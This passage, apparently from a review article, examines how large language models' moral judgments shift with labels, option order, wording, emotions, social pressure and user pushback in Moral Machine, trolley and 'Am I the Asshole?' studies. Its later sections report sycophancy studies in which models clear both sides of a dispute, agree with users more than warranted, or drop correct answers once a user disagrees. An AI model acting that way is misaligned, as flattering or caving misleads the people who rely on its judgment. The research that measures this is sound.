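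In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and got virtually the same results. But when they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's valid answers were "(B)", and almost every preference reversed.

This was odd, because a model that always answers "(B)" should show no preferences if each kind of group appears equally often under each label. Oh and Demberg found that the dataset was not balanced in this way. Choosing the first option saved the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller group in 2,086. Pets, men, and old, fit or high-status people were also about three times as common under the first label as under the second. In scenarios with passengers on one side and pedestrians on the other, passengers always had one label and pedestrians the other.

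A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have spared the larger group 75% of the time and appeared to have a 50-point preference for saving more lives. One that always answered "Case 2" would have appeared to have a 50-point preference for saving fewer.

The more strongly a model leaned toward one label, the more this imbalance distorted its original results. Llama 2 chose "Case 1" in 53% of its valid answers, which would by itself create a preference of only 3 points. GPT-4 leaned further, choosing "Case 2" 59% of the time and "Case 1" 33% of the time on a corrected dataset. The same lean in the original dataset would have added about 15 points to its apparent preference for people over pets and taken about 14 points off its apparent preference for saving more lives, two preferences that humans share.

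Oh and Demberg rebuilt the dataset so that each attribute appeared about equally often under each label. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, then chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of scenarios and showed hardly any preferences, apart from one for sparing passengers. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed several preferences, but many differed substantially from those Takemoto reported.

### How often small changes flip the answer

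Oh and Demberg used the balanced dataset to test four open models on 16 versions of the prompt. The table gives flip rates for some of the changes, and its last row gives the share of scenarios in which the model made the same choice under all 16 versions.

| Change from the original prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)/(B)" instead of "Case 1/Case 2" | 53.2% | 38.3% | 36.4% | 19.8% |
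| Labels swapped, scenarios in place | 65.0% | 10.0% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Scenarios swapped, labels in place | 51.7% | 78.2% | 43.1% | 19.3% |
| Double bars between sections | 25.4% | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| Same choice under all 16 prompts | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Some of these flips are due to chance, because Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and did not subtract a noise floor, the share of verdicts that would flip if the same prompt were repeated. The flip rate with the double bars gives a rough upper limit on that share, since a changed prompt should flip at least as many verdicts as a repeated one. Llama 3.1 70B's noise floor was therefore probably no higher than about 11%, so swapping the labels still had a clear effect.

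Mistral usually kept the same scenario when the labels were swapped, but switched when the scenarios changed places. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label. A preference for one position fits the results better, because a model that always picked the same label would have switched scenarios in both tests. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, notes that researchers still dispute the direction of such biases. The direction may depend on the model. Huang found that both Gemini models leaned toward the first option, while every Claude configuration with a sizeable position bias leaned toward the last. The same model could lean the other way when the labels were different.

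Position effects are not always large. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each and classed the effect of position as negligible. But it pooled the models' answers, so opposite biases could have cancelled out. Even in the pooled answers, about 15% of selections for some types of answer came from the first position, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Oh and Demberg also looked at about 1,000 scenarios per attribute in which the two groups differed only in that attribute. For each change, they compared the model's answers to the original prompt, the changed prompt, and the changed prompt with "(A)/(B)" labels. Averaged over the changes, Llama 3.1 70B's three answers were not all the same in 16% of the choices between people and pets, 22% of those between more and fewer lives, 59% of those about age, and 70% of those about gender. Three coin tosses would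 fail to match 75% of the time, so the model's choices about gender were close to random. Its preference for people over pets was fairly steady, with inconsistent answers in only 4–7% of cases under five of the seven changes.

In a control test, one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B picked the harmless option 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% of the time with letters, so it could follow the task. Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models fail at moral reasoning in particular. That conclusion is too strong for some of the attributes. Someone who values men's and women's lives equally would have to choose arbitrarily if forced to choose between them, so inconsistency about gender is compatible with that view. Inconsistency is harder to justify in the choices between more and fewer lives, where Llama 3 8B's answers disagreed 45% of the time.

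*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come systematically closer to human preferences in these dilemmas. This may be partly because larger models have weaker answering habits, such as picking an option by its label. A model that picks this way can't match human preferences on a balanced set of scenarios.

### "Should I pull the lever?"

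The trolley problem shows how much a question's form can matter. In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. They told each model that it knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and requested only a yes or no and the number of people who would die. Across 1,000 requests to each model, GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never answered "yes" to pushing the person, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. They took this as evidence that models that reason better may become more utilitarian, or more willing to sacrifice one person to save five.

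*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. Himmelreich then tried other prompts, 100 times each. One listed the options as "No or Yes", another described the case instead of naming it, and a third kept the name but asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers and, in brackets, the percentage of answers with no clear yes or no where this was above 5%.

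| Case and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever: GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| Lever: GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 |
| Push: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push: GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Push: o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
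| Push: o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 |

When the prompt described the lever case or asked about permissibility, all four models approved almost every time. The gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models therefore depended on the original prompt. The footbridge results give more support to Pfeffer and colleagues, because both reasoning models often approved of the push when the prompt described it, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did.

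GPT-4o-mini's answers are poor evidence on whether a model needs to reason to give utilitarian answers. It approved of pulling the lever in all 100 runs, but when Himmelreich reversed the question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, it still answered "yes" 91% of the time. This lean toward "yes" is the opposite of what Cheung and colleagues found in the models they tested. GPT-4o-mini doesn't agree with every question, though, since it almost always answered "no" to "Should I push?". o3-mini endorsed pulling the lever in all 100 runs of each version.

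### Refusals mistaken for verdicts

GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers to the lever question was well below o1-mini's 99%, partly because GPT-4o often gave no verdict. In the original study, 28% of its answers were neither "yes" nor "no". In Himmelreich's repetition of 1,000 runs, 49% were neither, 30% were "yes" and 21% were "no". Among the runs that gave a verdict, 57% in the first study and 59% in the second approved of pulling the lever, so the low share of "yes" answers doesn't indicate moral disapproval.

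GPT-4o's refusal rate depends on how refusals are counted. Many of its replies began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length without taking a side. Himmelreich followed the original study in treating these as engagement, which gives a refusal rate of 14%. Counting them all as refusals raises the rate to 44%.

Himmelreich argues that "Should I?" sounds like a request for advice and triggers a safety refusal, and that GPT-4o's low "yes" rate is therefore not evidence about its ethics. The refusals do undermine the original comparison, but a request for advice can't be enough to trigger one, because the described version also asked "Should I?" and GPT-4o answered "yes" every time. When Himmelreich changed the question to "Should you pull the lever?", the refusals disappeared, but the answers were still divided, with 59% "no" and 38% "yes".

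The prompts may also have differed in whether they asked for the number of deaths. Himmelreich's supplement prints the described and permissibility versions without that request. If the models received them in that form, dropping the request could have contributed to the change.

In the footbridge case, o3-mini and o3 refused less often and answered "no" more often when "No" was listed first. Refusals by o3-mini fell from 86% to 52%, and its "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%. For o3, refusals fell from 55% to 28% and "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%. The share of "yes" answers hardly changed in either model, so a study that reported only that share would have missed the effect.

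Other studies create a different problem by removing refusals from the data. Their results show what a model chooses but not how often it declines to choose. Takemoto discarded refusals, along with all data from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which almost never gave a valid answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), which used 640 trolley-type cases, asked again whenever a model refused or ignored the answer format, until it produced a decision.

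### The same model nine days later

Himmelreich collected the 1,000-run data on 5 March 2026 and the data on the other prompts on 14 March. Both sets included the original lever question, put to the same dated version of GPT-4o with the same settings, but the share of "yes" answers dropped from 30% to 14%. Chance can't easily explain a drop this large, and there was no sign of a gradual decline during the first session, when the share was almost exactly 30% in each quarter.

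Most of the change was in refusals and other unclear replies, which rose from 49% to 69%. Among the clear answers, approval fell from 59% to 45%, but the 45% is based on only 31 answers, so chance could easily account for a drop of that size. The drift may therefore have affected how often the model answered clearly without changing which answer it tended to give.

Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in other software that runs around the model. OpenAI returns a code that identifies this setup with each response, but Himmelreich did not record it, so the cause remains unknown. Huang's supplement also describes a case in which a model's behaviour changed but its name did not. Comparing two prompts is therefore safer when the experimenter alternates them within a single session, because otherwise a change in the service can look like a framing effect.

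### Whether "should I?" and "is it permissible?" ask the same thing

Himmelreich's description of the reworded prompts as "semantically equivalent" is doubtful for the permissibility question. Someone who thinks pulling the lever is allowed but not required could consistently answer "no" to "Should I?" and "yes" to "Is it permissible?" GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92% on the footbridge case fits this pattern. The jump might show instability, or it might reflect a consistent, if unusual, position that pushing is optional.

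The objection matters less for GPT-4o's answers about the lever. Its "yes" rate rose to 99% on the permissibility question, but it also rose to 100% when Himmelreich described the case and still asked "Should I pull the lever?". The description adds no moral facts for a model whose training covered the trolley problem, so comparing the "Should I" prompts with and without it gives better evidence of a framing effect.

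The difference in meaning between "should" and "permissible" can't reconcile the reasoning models' answers. If someone should do something, it must be permissible, so a consistent respondent ought to say "yes" to the permissibility question at least as often as to "Should I?". The reasoning models said "yes" to it less often. o3 said that the user should push in 43% of runs when the prompt described the case, but called the push permissible in only 9% when the prompt named the case. For o3-mini, the figures were 71% and 53%. Because the prompts also differed in whether they described the case, the results don't show which difference mattered.

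### When a model follows the last option

Older results from GPT-3.5 show that format can affect a model's answer to one question but not to another. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, surveys from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. When they asked the model to describe its politics on a scale ending with "strongly conservative", it described itself as conservative in 99.6% of 1,030 runs.

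When the scale ended with "strongly liberal" instead, the model chose that description 99.3% of the time. In both cases it nearly always picked the last option on the list. The moral attitudes it reported afterwards resembled those of conservatives more than those of liberals, whichever label it had chosen.

Changing the order of the options barely affected the model's answer to the footbridge case. It called the push impermissible in 100% of runs with one order and over 99% with the other. It also did so in all 982 runs in which Park and colleagues told it to answer as a person with a randomly chosen age, religion and education. In Many Labs 2, 83% of the 6,842 people who answered this question called the push impermissible.

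Park and colleagues reversed the options for nine questions that the model had almost always answered the same way, and six of the answers stayed the same. Two questions about a company chairman used similar scales, but the order of the options largely determined the answer to only one of them. When the chairman's decision had a harmful side effect, the model assigned him the most blame in 100% of runs in one order and 94% in the other. When the side effect was helpful, it gave him the most praise in over 99% of runs in one order and no praise in 96% in the other.

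### What a forced choice measures

Labels and separators are the clearest examples of surface noise. Option order is a less certain example because it also affects how people answer surveys. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people. None of the experiments above tested its changed formats on people.

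Surface features of the question don't explain every verdict, though. GPT-4o rejected the push under all four prompts, and Llama 3.1 70B kept choosing people over pets under most changes of format. This fits Huang's finding that answering habits matter most when a model is nearly undecided. A forced choice makes the model answer even then, and an option's label or position can determine which one it picks. Averaging the answers over both orders doesn't show that a nearly indifferent model has a moral preference.

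Huang tested whether models' judgments are steadier without fixed options. Models rated each course of action on numerical scales in 24 forms. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's position on a dilemma typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, while the biases in yes/no questions reached 0.9. In a separate test, models wrote what they would do in their own words, and two other models classified the decision. In 97.5% of 23,035 responses, both classifiers judged that the model had committed to a course of action. The written decisions agreed well with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. These results are strong evidence that the answers of these newer models contain more than noise, but weaker evidence that the models hold a moral view, because memorised answers could be just as steady.

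Models may also prefer not to decide when a prompt allows it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let six open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and two Qwen3.5 models, hand over Moral Machine dilemmas instead of deciding them, and they did so in 68% to 100% of cases. That could reflect uncertainty about the dilemmas or a trained habit of caution, but neither would show in the answers to a prompt that accepts only "Case 1" or "Case 2".

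## Everyday dilemmas told in different ways

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice describe quarrels with a partner or a parent far more often than runaway trolleys, and the model has only their account. Either side could describe the same quarrel, in more or less detail and with or without an apology.

Early work studied this through paraphrase. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri and colleagues (2024) asked models the same moral questions in different words and used entropy, a measure of disorder, to score how much the answers differed in meaning. The score can be calculated without knowing the right answer, which suits moral questions. But two answers can differ widely in meaning and still give the same verdict, so the score doesn't show how often rewording changes the verdict.

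In *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) counted how often models changed their verdicts when the same conflict was presented differently. They took 2,939 conflicts posted on "Am I the Asshole?" in early 2025 and made 11 variants of each. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B gave 129,156 judgments in total. In each, the model blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answered that it needed more information.

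A separate language model wrote the variants from fixed instructions. Three were surface edits, which removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. Six added a persuasion cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The last two changed how the story was told. One used the third person and called the narrator "the main person", and the other kept the first person but removed all references to Reddit.

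Two people checked 100 of the variants and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. One found other, unintended changes in 19% of the variants and the other in 8%, and they flagged the same variants no more often than chance would predict.

### Small edits and the noise floor

The table shows how often each kind of change altered a model's verdict. The last three rows cover changes to the instructions and come from a smaller test with 100 unedited posts.

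| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise floor) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Third person, or no Reddit terms | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
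| Instructions in the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Free-form advice | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |

Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, slightly less than the average noise floor, which is how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models are robust to these edits. Their conclusion is roughly right, but the noise floor looks too high. DeepSeek's verdicts apparently changed more often when the prompt was identical (13.4%) than when a detail of the story changed (8.2%), which would be very strange if both figures measured the same thing.

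The likely reason is that the noise floor counts any disagreement among three runs of each prompt, whereas a flip rate compares only two verdicts. If a model's output varies between two verdicts, one of which has probability p, three runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p) and two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). The noise floor for a pair of verdicts would then be two-thirds of the published figure, or about 9% for DeepSeek and 5.5% on average. Surface edits would add about two percentage points to that average. The largest increase would be for GPT-4.1, from 2.6% to 7.3%.

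Even with this correction, trivial details of a story have little effect on these models' judgments. The effect is far smaller than the one Oh and Demberg found by relabelling the options in self-driving-car dilemmas, though they tested older and mostly smaller models.

### Changing who tells the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the much higher flip rate of 24.3% to a change in point of view. This rate is the average of the third-person version (27.3%) and the first-person version (21.3%). But the original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version did not change the narrator.

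The rewording replaced Reddit's vocabulary in both the post and the judging prompt. "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?", and the prompt offered labels such as "At_Fault" and "Everyone_At_Fault" instead of Reddit's, such as "You're the Asshole". This was enough to change more than a fifth of verdicts, so the new question and labels may account for much more of the 27.3% of verdicts that changed in the third-person version than the change of narrator does. Comparing the first-person and third-person variants under the same labels would give a better estimate of the narrator's effect.

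Some of these changes in verdict may be reasonable, since a person can be at fault without being an asshole. Across the two variants combined, the models less often blamed only one side and more often blamed everyone or no one, as one might expect from a milder word for blame.

A change of narrator can also convey real information. A first-person narrator has an interest in the outcome, and a careful reader allows for what they may have left out. A neutral third-person summary reads more like established fact. Rewriting can also lose details. In one of the published examples, the ex-boyfriend in a story about a gaming chair becomes "their partner", which leaves out the partner's sex.

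Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had people check the quality of the variants but not judge who was at fault in them, so the results can't show whether the models' sensitivity is learned.

### Changing the instructions

In the main experiment, the models gave a verdict and then explained it. Reversing this order changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate block of text that a developer gives a model before the user's message, changed 22.5%, but the rate was much higher for GPT-4.1 (39%) than for Claude (11%). The published system prompt also has shorter definitions of the verdicts than the original instructions, so placement may not be the only cause.

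Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions matter more than the way the story is told. But part of the difference comes from the choice of stories. Verdicts that the other party was at fault changed least often, and they made up 56% of the original verdicts in the main experiment but only about a third in the sample used to test the instructions. Almost any change to the prompt would therefore have flipped more verdicts in that sample.

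Reasoning before answering made little difference to consistency. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking on and 67.8% with it off. The figure was 61.3% for DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of V3, and 58.6% for V3 itself. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but the two models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Verdicts were less consistent on stories where the models checked their conclusions more in their written reasoning, probably because difficult stories cause both.

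### Where the flips concentrate

The least stable verdict was that no one was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report two flip rates for it, 30.2% and 54.0%, without explaining how they differ. They give the higher rate alongside 50.6% for "everyone", 29.8% for the narrator and 8.9% for the other party. These four rates can't be averages over the 11 variants because, given how common each verdict was, they would imply a flip rate of at least 18% across all verdicts, and the reported rate is 12.4%. The 30.2% figure, which they call an overall rate, is compatible with 12.4% and is safer to use.

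Flips were also more common on stories where a model had already given mixed verdicts in repeated runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this to mean that rewording changes the verdict in ambiguous cases, but many of those flips could be random variation. The predicted flip rates for the stories with the most mixed verdicts were between 35% and 55%. If a model splits 70–30 between two verdicts on a story, two runs with the same wording will differ 42% of the time.

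Users are most likely to want advice on the cases where the models' judgments are unstable. Of the flips caused by changes to the story, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

### When self-defence backfires

The persuasion cues raised the flip rate less than the change of vocabulary did, but their effects had a clearer direction. Three cues made the narrator look guilty by adding an expression of guilt, an admission that this had happened before, or a report that other people thought the narrator was wrong. The last had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

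The other three cues were meant to make the narrator look innocent, but one had the opposite effect. In one story, a man's girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asks if she is sure and tries to change her mind, and she feels judged. Three of the four models blamed no one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." All three switched to blaming him, and Claude's explanation called him "paternalistic".

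Such self-justification had a much smaller average effect, raising verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. Still, across the three "innocent" cues, 1,404 of the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame went against the narrator and 938 went in the narrator's favour.

This is hard to call a framing effect in the strict sense. An admission that "this isn't the first time" is a new fact, and other people's opinions are at least weak evidence. Even the man's statement that he did nothing wrong is some evidence about him, since someone who has upset his girlfriend and feels no doubt about it may be more controlling than someone who asks whether he went too far. Without human verdicts on the same stories, we can't tell whether the models have picked up how human readers react to defensiveness or are reacting to a phrase.

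### Adding an emotion

A narrator's feelings are another cue that may or may not count as evidence. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added one emotion to short descriptions of everyday acts, many of them controversial. For example, "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became "Feeling joy, I am buying..." or "Feeling remorse, I am buying...". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7.

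Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Qwen3-8B's ratings changed the most, rising 1.21 points with positive emotions and falling 1.15 with negative ones. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less, and Gemini's fell slightly with positive emotions. The variants also turned a fragment into a full first-person sentence, which may itself have affected the ratings, so the gap between the positive and negative versions is better evidence of emotion's effect than either shift alone.

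Saim and Jiang say that emotions reversed binary moral judgments in up to 20% of cases. The figure comes from 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, a person might be justified in expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because his brother has died. A reversal meant that the unreasonable pair got the higher average rating once the emotion was added, not that a model changed a yes/no answer. Such a reversal is still a serious failure, because all four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions, which gives no reason to change their order.

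Some emotions went against the general pattern. Remorse raised the ratings and relief lowered them. The effect of remorse makes sense if a model treats it as a sign of good character, but it seems to conflict with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's result that a narrator who expresses guilt gets more of the blame. Models judged the act in one test and who was at fault in the other, and the two tests mostly used different models.

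Human annotators showed no such systematic shifts in Saim and Jiang's comparison. This counts against the idea that the models learned these reactions from how people judge, although the models could still have learned that cheerful words and approval tend to occur together in text.

### Being told what others think

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied the effect of social pressure on nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and several from the Llama and Qwen3 families. They told the models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving reasons or new facts. Some of these nudges pointed toward the answer marked correct in a benchmark (a standard test set), and others pointed away from it.

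On factual questions, strong nudges corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and made 31.8% of right answers wrong. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8% and made 37.1% wrong. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones.

The moral result doesn't support this, because the models' answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any nudge, which is about chance with two options per question. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, its "right" answers are a random half of them, so it should follow nudges away from "right" and "wrong" answers at about the same rate, however good or bad its moral judgment is. On the factual questions, Llama 3.2 1B, which got 53% right, likewise followed both kinds of nudge at nearly the same rate, while GPT-4o, which got 85% right, followed helpful nudges three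 times as often as harmful ones.

GPT-4o's score of 48.6% on the moral questions is surprising, since most items in the benchmark, ETHICS, have fairly clear answers. The format or labels may have caused a problem. The experiment is better evidence of how much models differ in yielding to a bare appeal to authority or popularity. On moral questions, a misleading nudge changed 10.4% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers and 68.2% of GPT-4o-mini's.

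### Siding with whoever tells the story

A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them more than is warranted. A direct test is to tell it the same conflict from both sides. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025), a benchmark, pairs posts from "Am I the Asshole?" with versions in which the other party tells the story. In 48% of cases, the 11 models tested told both the wronged party and the person at fault that they were not in the wrong.

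In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test with newer models and 1,000 pairs of stories. They compared each company's consumer app with its API, which software developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43.0% in the app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app than through the API. Companies often add their own instructions to their apps, which may explain the differences, but Klem and Peters could not test this. Random variation is unlikely to explain them, because three runs in the app gave the same result for 91.4% of pairs.

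One of Klem and Peters's own examples suggests that a model can clear both parties to a dispute without judging inconsistently, though they argue that it can't. In one version, a 15-year-old asks about being angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks about going out for "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. Someone could reasonably say that the teenager was not wrong to be annoyed and the mother was not wrong to go. The models had to choose between "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole", so the only way to find no one at fault was to answer "Not the Asshole" both times. Also, only the mother's version mentions that she needed the break.

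A model that chose "Not the Asshole" by default would produce the same result even if it had no tendency to please the user. A better test keeps the story the same and changes only whether the model is speaking to the person involved. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) ran this test on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their replies to users were more agreeable or more noncommittal than their independent verdicts on the same actions and opinions.

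Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar pattern when they gave the models a story with no instruction to judge it. Verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies to the unedited posts gave no verdict. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice.

Another language model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts, but it agreed with two human raters on only 48% and 56% of a small sample, while the raters agreed with each other on 68%. The 55% flip rate for free-form advice is therefore not a reliable measure of how often the models' verdicts changed. Sorting errors are less likely to explain the fall in blame, because the sorting was much more accurate on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. Even if every reply with no verdict had been a criticism of the narrator, the share of replies blaming the narrator would have risen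 only to about 30%.

Reasoning may reduce this tendency. Wang reports in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that DeepSeek R1 sided with both narrators less often. This is weak evidence because it comes from a five-week student project that tested one reasoning model.

### When a user pushes back

Users often push back on a verdict they don't like, and researchers usually summarise how often a model then changes its answer as a single flip rate. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows how much that rate leaves out. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, mostly from 2026, on 240 short first-person stories from the commonsense section of ETHICS. Each model gave a verdict, read one line of pushback and answered again. They also did the same run without the pushback, and subtracted the flips that occurred there from the flips that occurred with it.

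The kind of pushback mattered a great deal. In one version, the user said they were fairly confident in the opposite verdict. In another, the user mildly questioned the answer without proposing a different one. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to four models' flip rates.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
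| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini would look far more sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 in a test where the only pushback was stated opinions, but less sycophantic in one that used only mild questions. Across ten of the models, rankings by the two kinds of pushback were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Claude Opus 5 barely changed its judgments under either kind.

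The effect was also much larger on stories where a model had no settled answer. Huang and Zhang had asked for each verdict 21 times beforehand. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's verdicts were most divided, the opposing opinion added 91.7 points to its flip rate. On stories where all 21 verdicts agreed, it added 17.5. This is better evidence than van Nuenen and Sachdeva's that a small cue can decide a close case, because the control run accounts for ordinary variation. Even a unanimous verdict can still change. Sonnet 5 said all 21 times that it was acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, then called this wrong after a user disagreed.

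Pushback can also strengthen the yes–no bias. When the models had to answer "yes" or "no", pushback often moved them toward "no" however Huang and Zhang phrased the question. The shift reached 26.4 points in Sonnet 4.6.

A flip rate also doesn't show whether a model gave in or corrected a mistake. Huang and Zhang could tell the two apart only in a second set of problems, where the answer was the result of a long calculation. When a user disagreed, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

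The moral stories allow no such check. The labels in ETHICS record what most people thought, but Huang and Zhang do not treat them as the truth, so they measured only whether a verdict changed. A user who simply disagrees gives the model no new reason, so a flip on a story like the one about the wound is more naturally read as the model giving in. On a story where the model's own verdicts had been split, the second answer might differ because the model gave more weight to something it had already considered, and the flip rate does not distinguish between these two explanations.

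## Whether models shift where people shift

If a model has learned from people how moral judgment varies with context, its verdicts should shift on the same dilemmas as people's. Equal average shifts don't show this, because they can come from different dilemmas. For example, an extra detail might raise people's approval by 20 percentage points in one dilemma and not change it in another, while a model's approval stays the same in the first and rises by 20 points in the second. The average shift is 10 points for both.

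*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) found that people and two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, all judged an act less permissible on average when the harm was a means to the goal than when it was a side effect, and less permissible when the harm was avoidable. But the two models often disagreed about individual items. Their permissibility ratings correlated at 0.63, and their ratings of whether the person intended the harm at only 0.30. At least one model must therefore have differed from people on many items, though some of the disagreement may be noise, because Claude rated each item only five times.

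### Adding a consequence, an emotion or a relationship

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made the comparison item by item. They took 302 short dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill", and had GPT-4o write up to three variants of each. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variant adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another adds a recording of the hostages screaming and pleading for help. In the third, the hostages are "your family".

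These variants are suited to testing whether models have learned to respond to the same details as people, since psychologists already had evidence that such details affect people's judgments. They don't test for framing effects in the strict sense, because replacing a threat to strangers with a threat to your family changes the facts, and a different verdict may be reasonable.

The preference shift is the probability that a model chooses the rule-breaking action with the added detail, minus the probability that it does so without it. For example, if a model chooses to kill the gang leader in 18 of 60 runs of the original dilemma and in 27 of 60 when the hostages are family, the shift is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Sauter and Schirmer gave each version to each model 60 times and averaged over three forms of the question and both orders of the options.

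The 22 models tested ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, consequences had the largest effect, followed by emotion and then relationships. Turning on reasoning changed GPT-5.1's average shifts by less than two points.

The experiment had no control in which the added detail was morally irrelevant, so some of the shift may come from adding any text at all. The models shifted least on the relationship variants, which mostly just replaced a word or two, while the consequence and emotion variants were about 10 to 12 words longer than the originals.

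People shifted in the same direction as the models, but the three details ranked in the opposite order by size of effect. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas and used the share who chose to break the rule as the choice probability, which was 0.57 without any added detail. Details about relationships raised it by 0.122, emotion by 0.105 and consequences by 0.083. They suggest that the survey encouraged emotional answers by telling people to go with their gut feeling, while the models responded more to an explicit justification.

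The order of the shifts in people is uncertain because the gap between the largest and smallest, 0.039, is smaller than the margin of error on either. There is better evidence that the models respond weakly to relationships, which had the smallest average effect on them under all four moral rules in the survey.

### Comparing dilemma by dilemma

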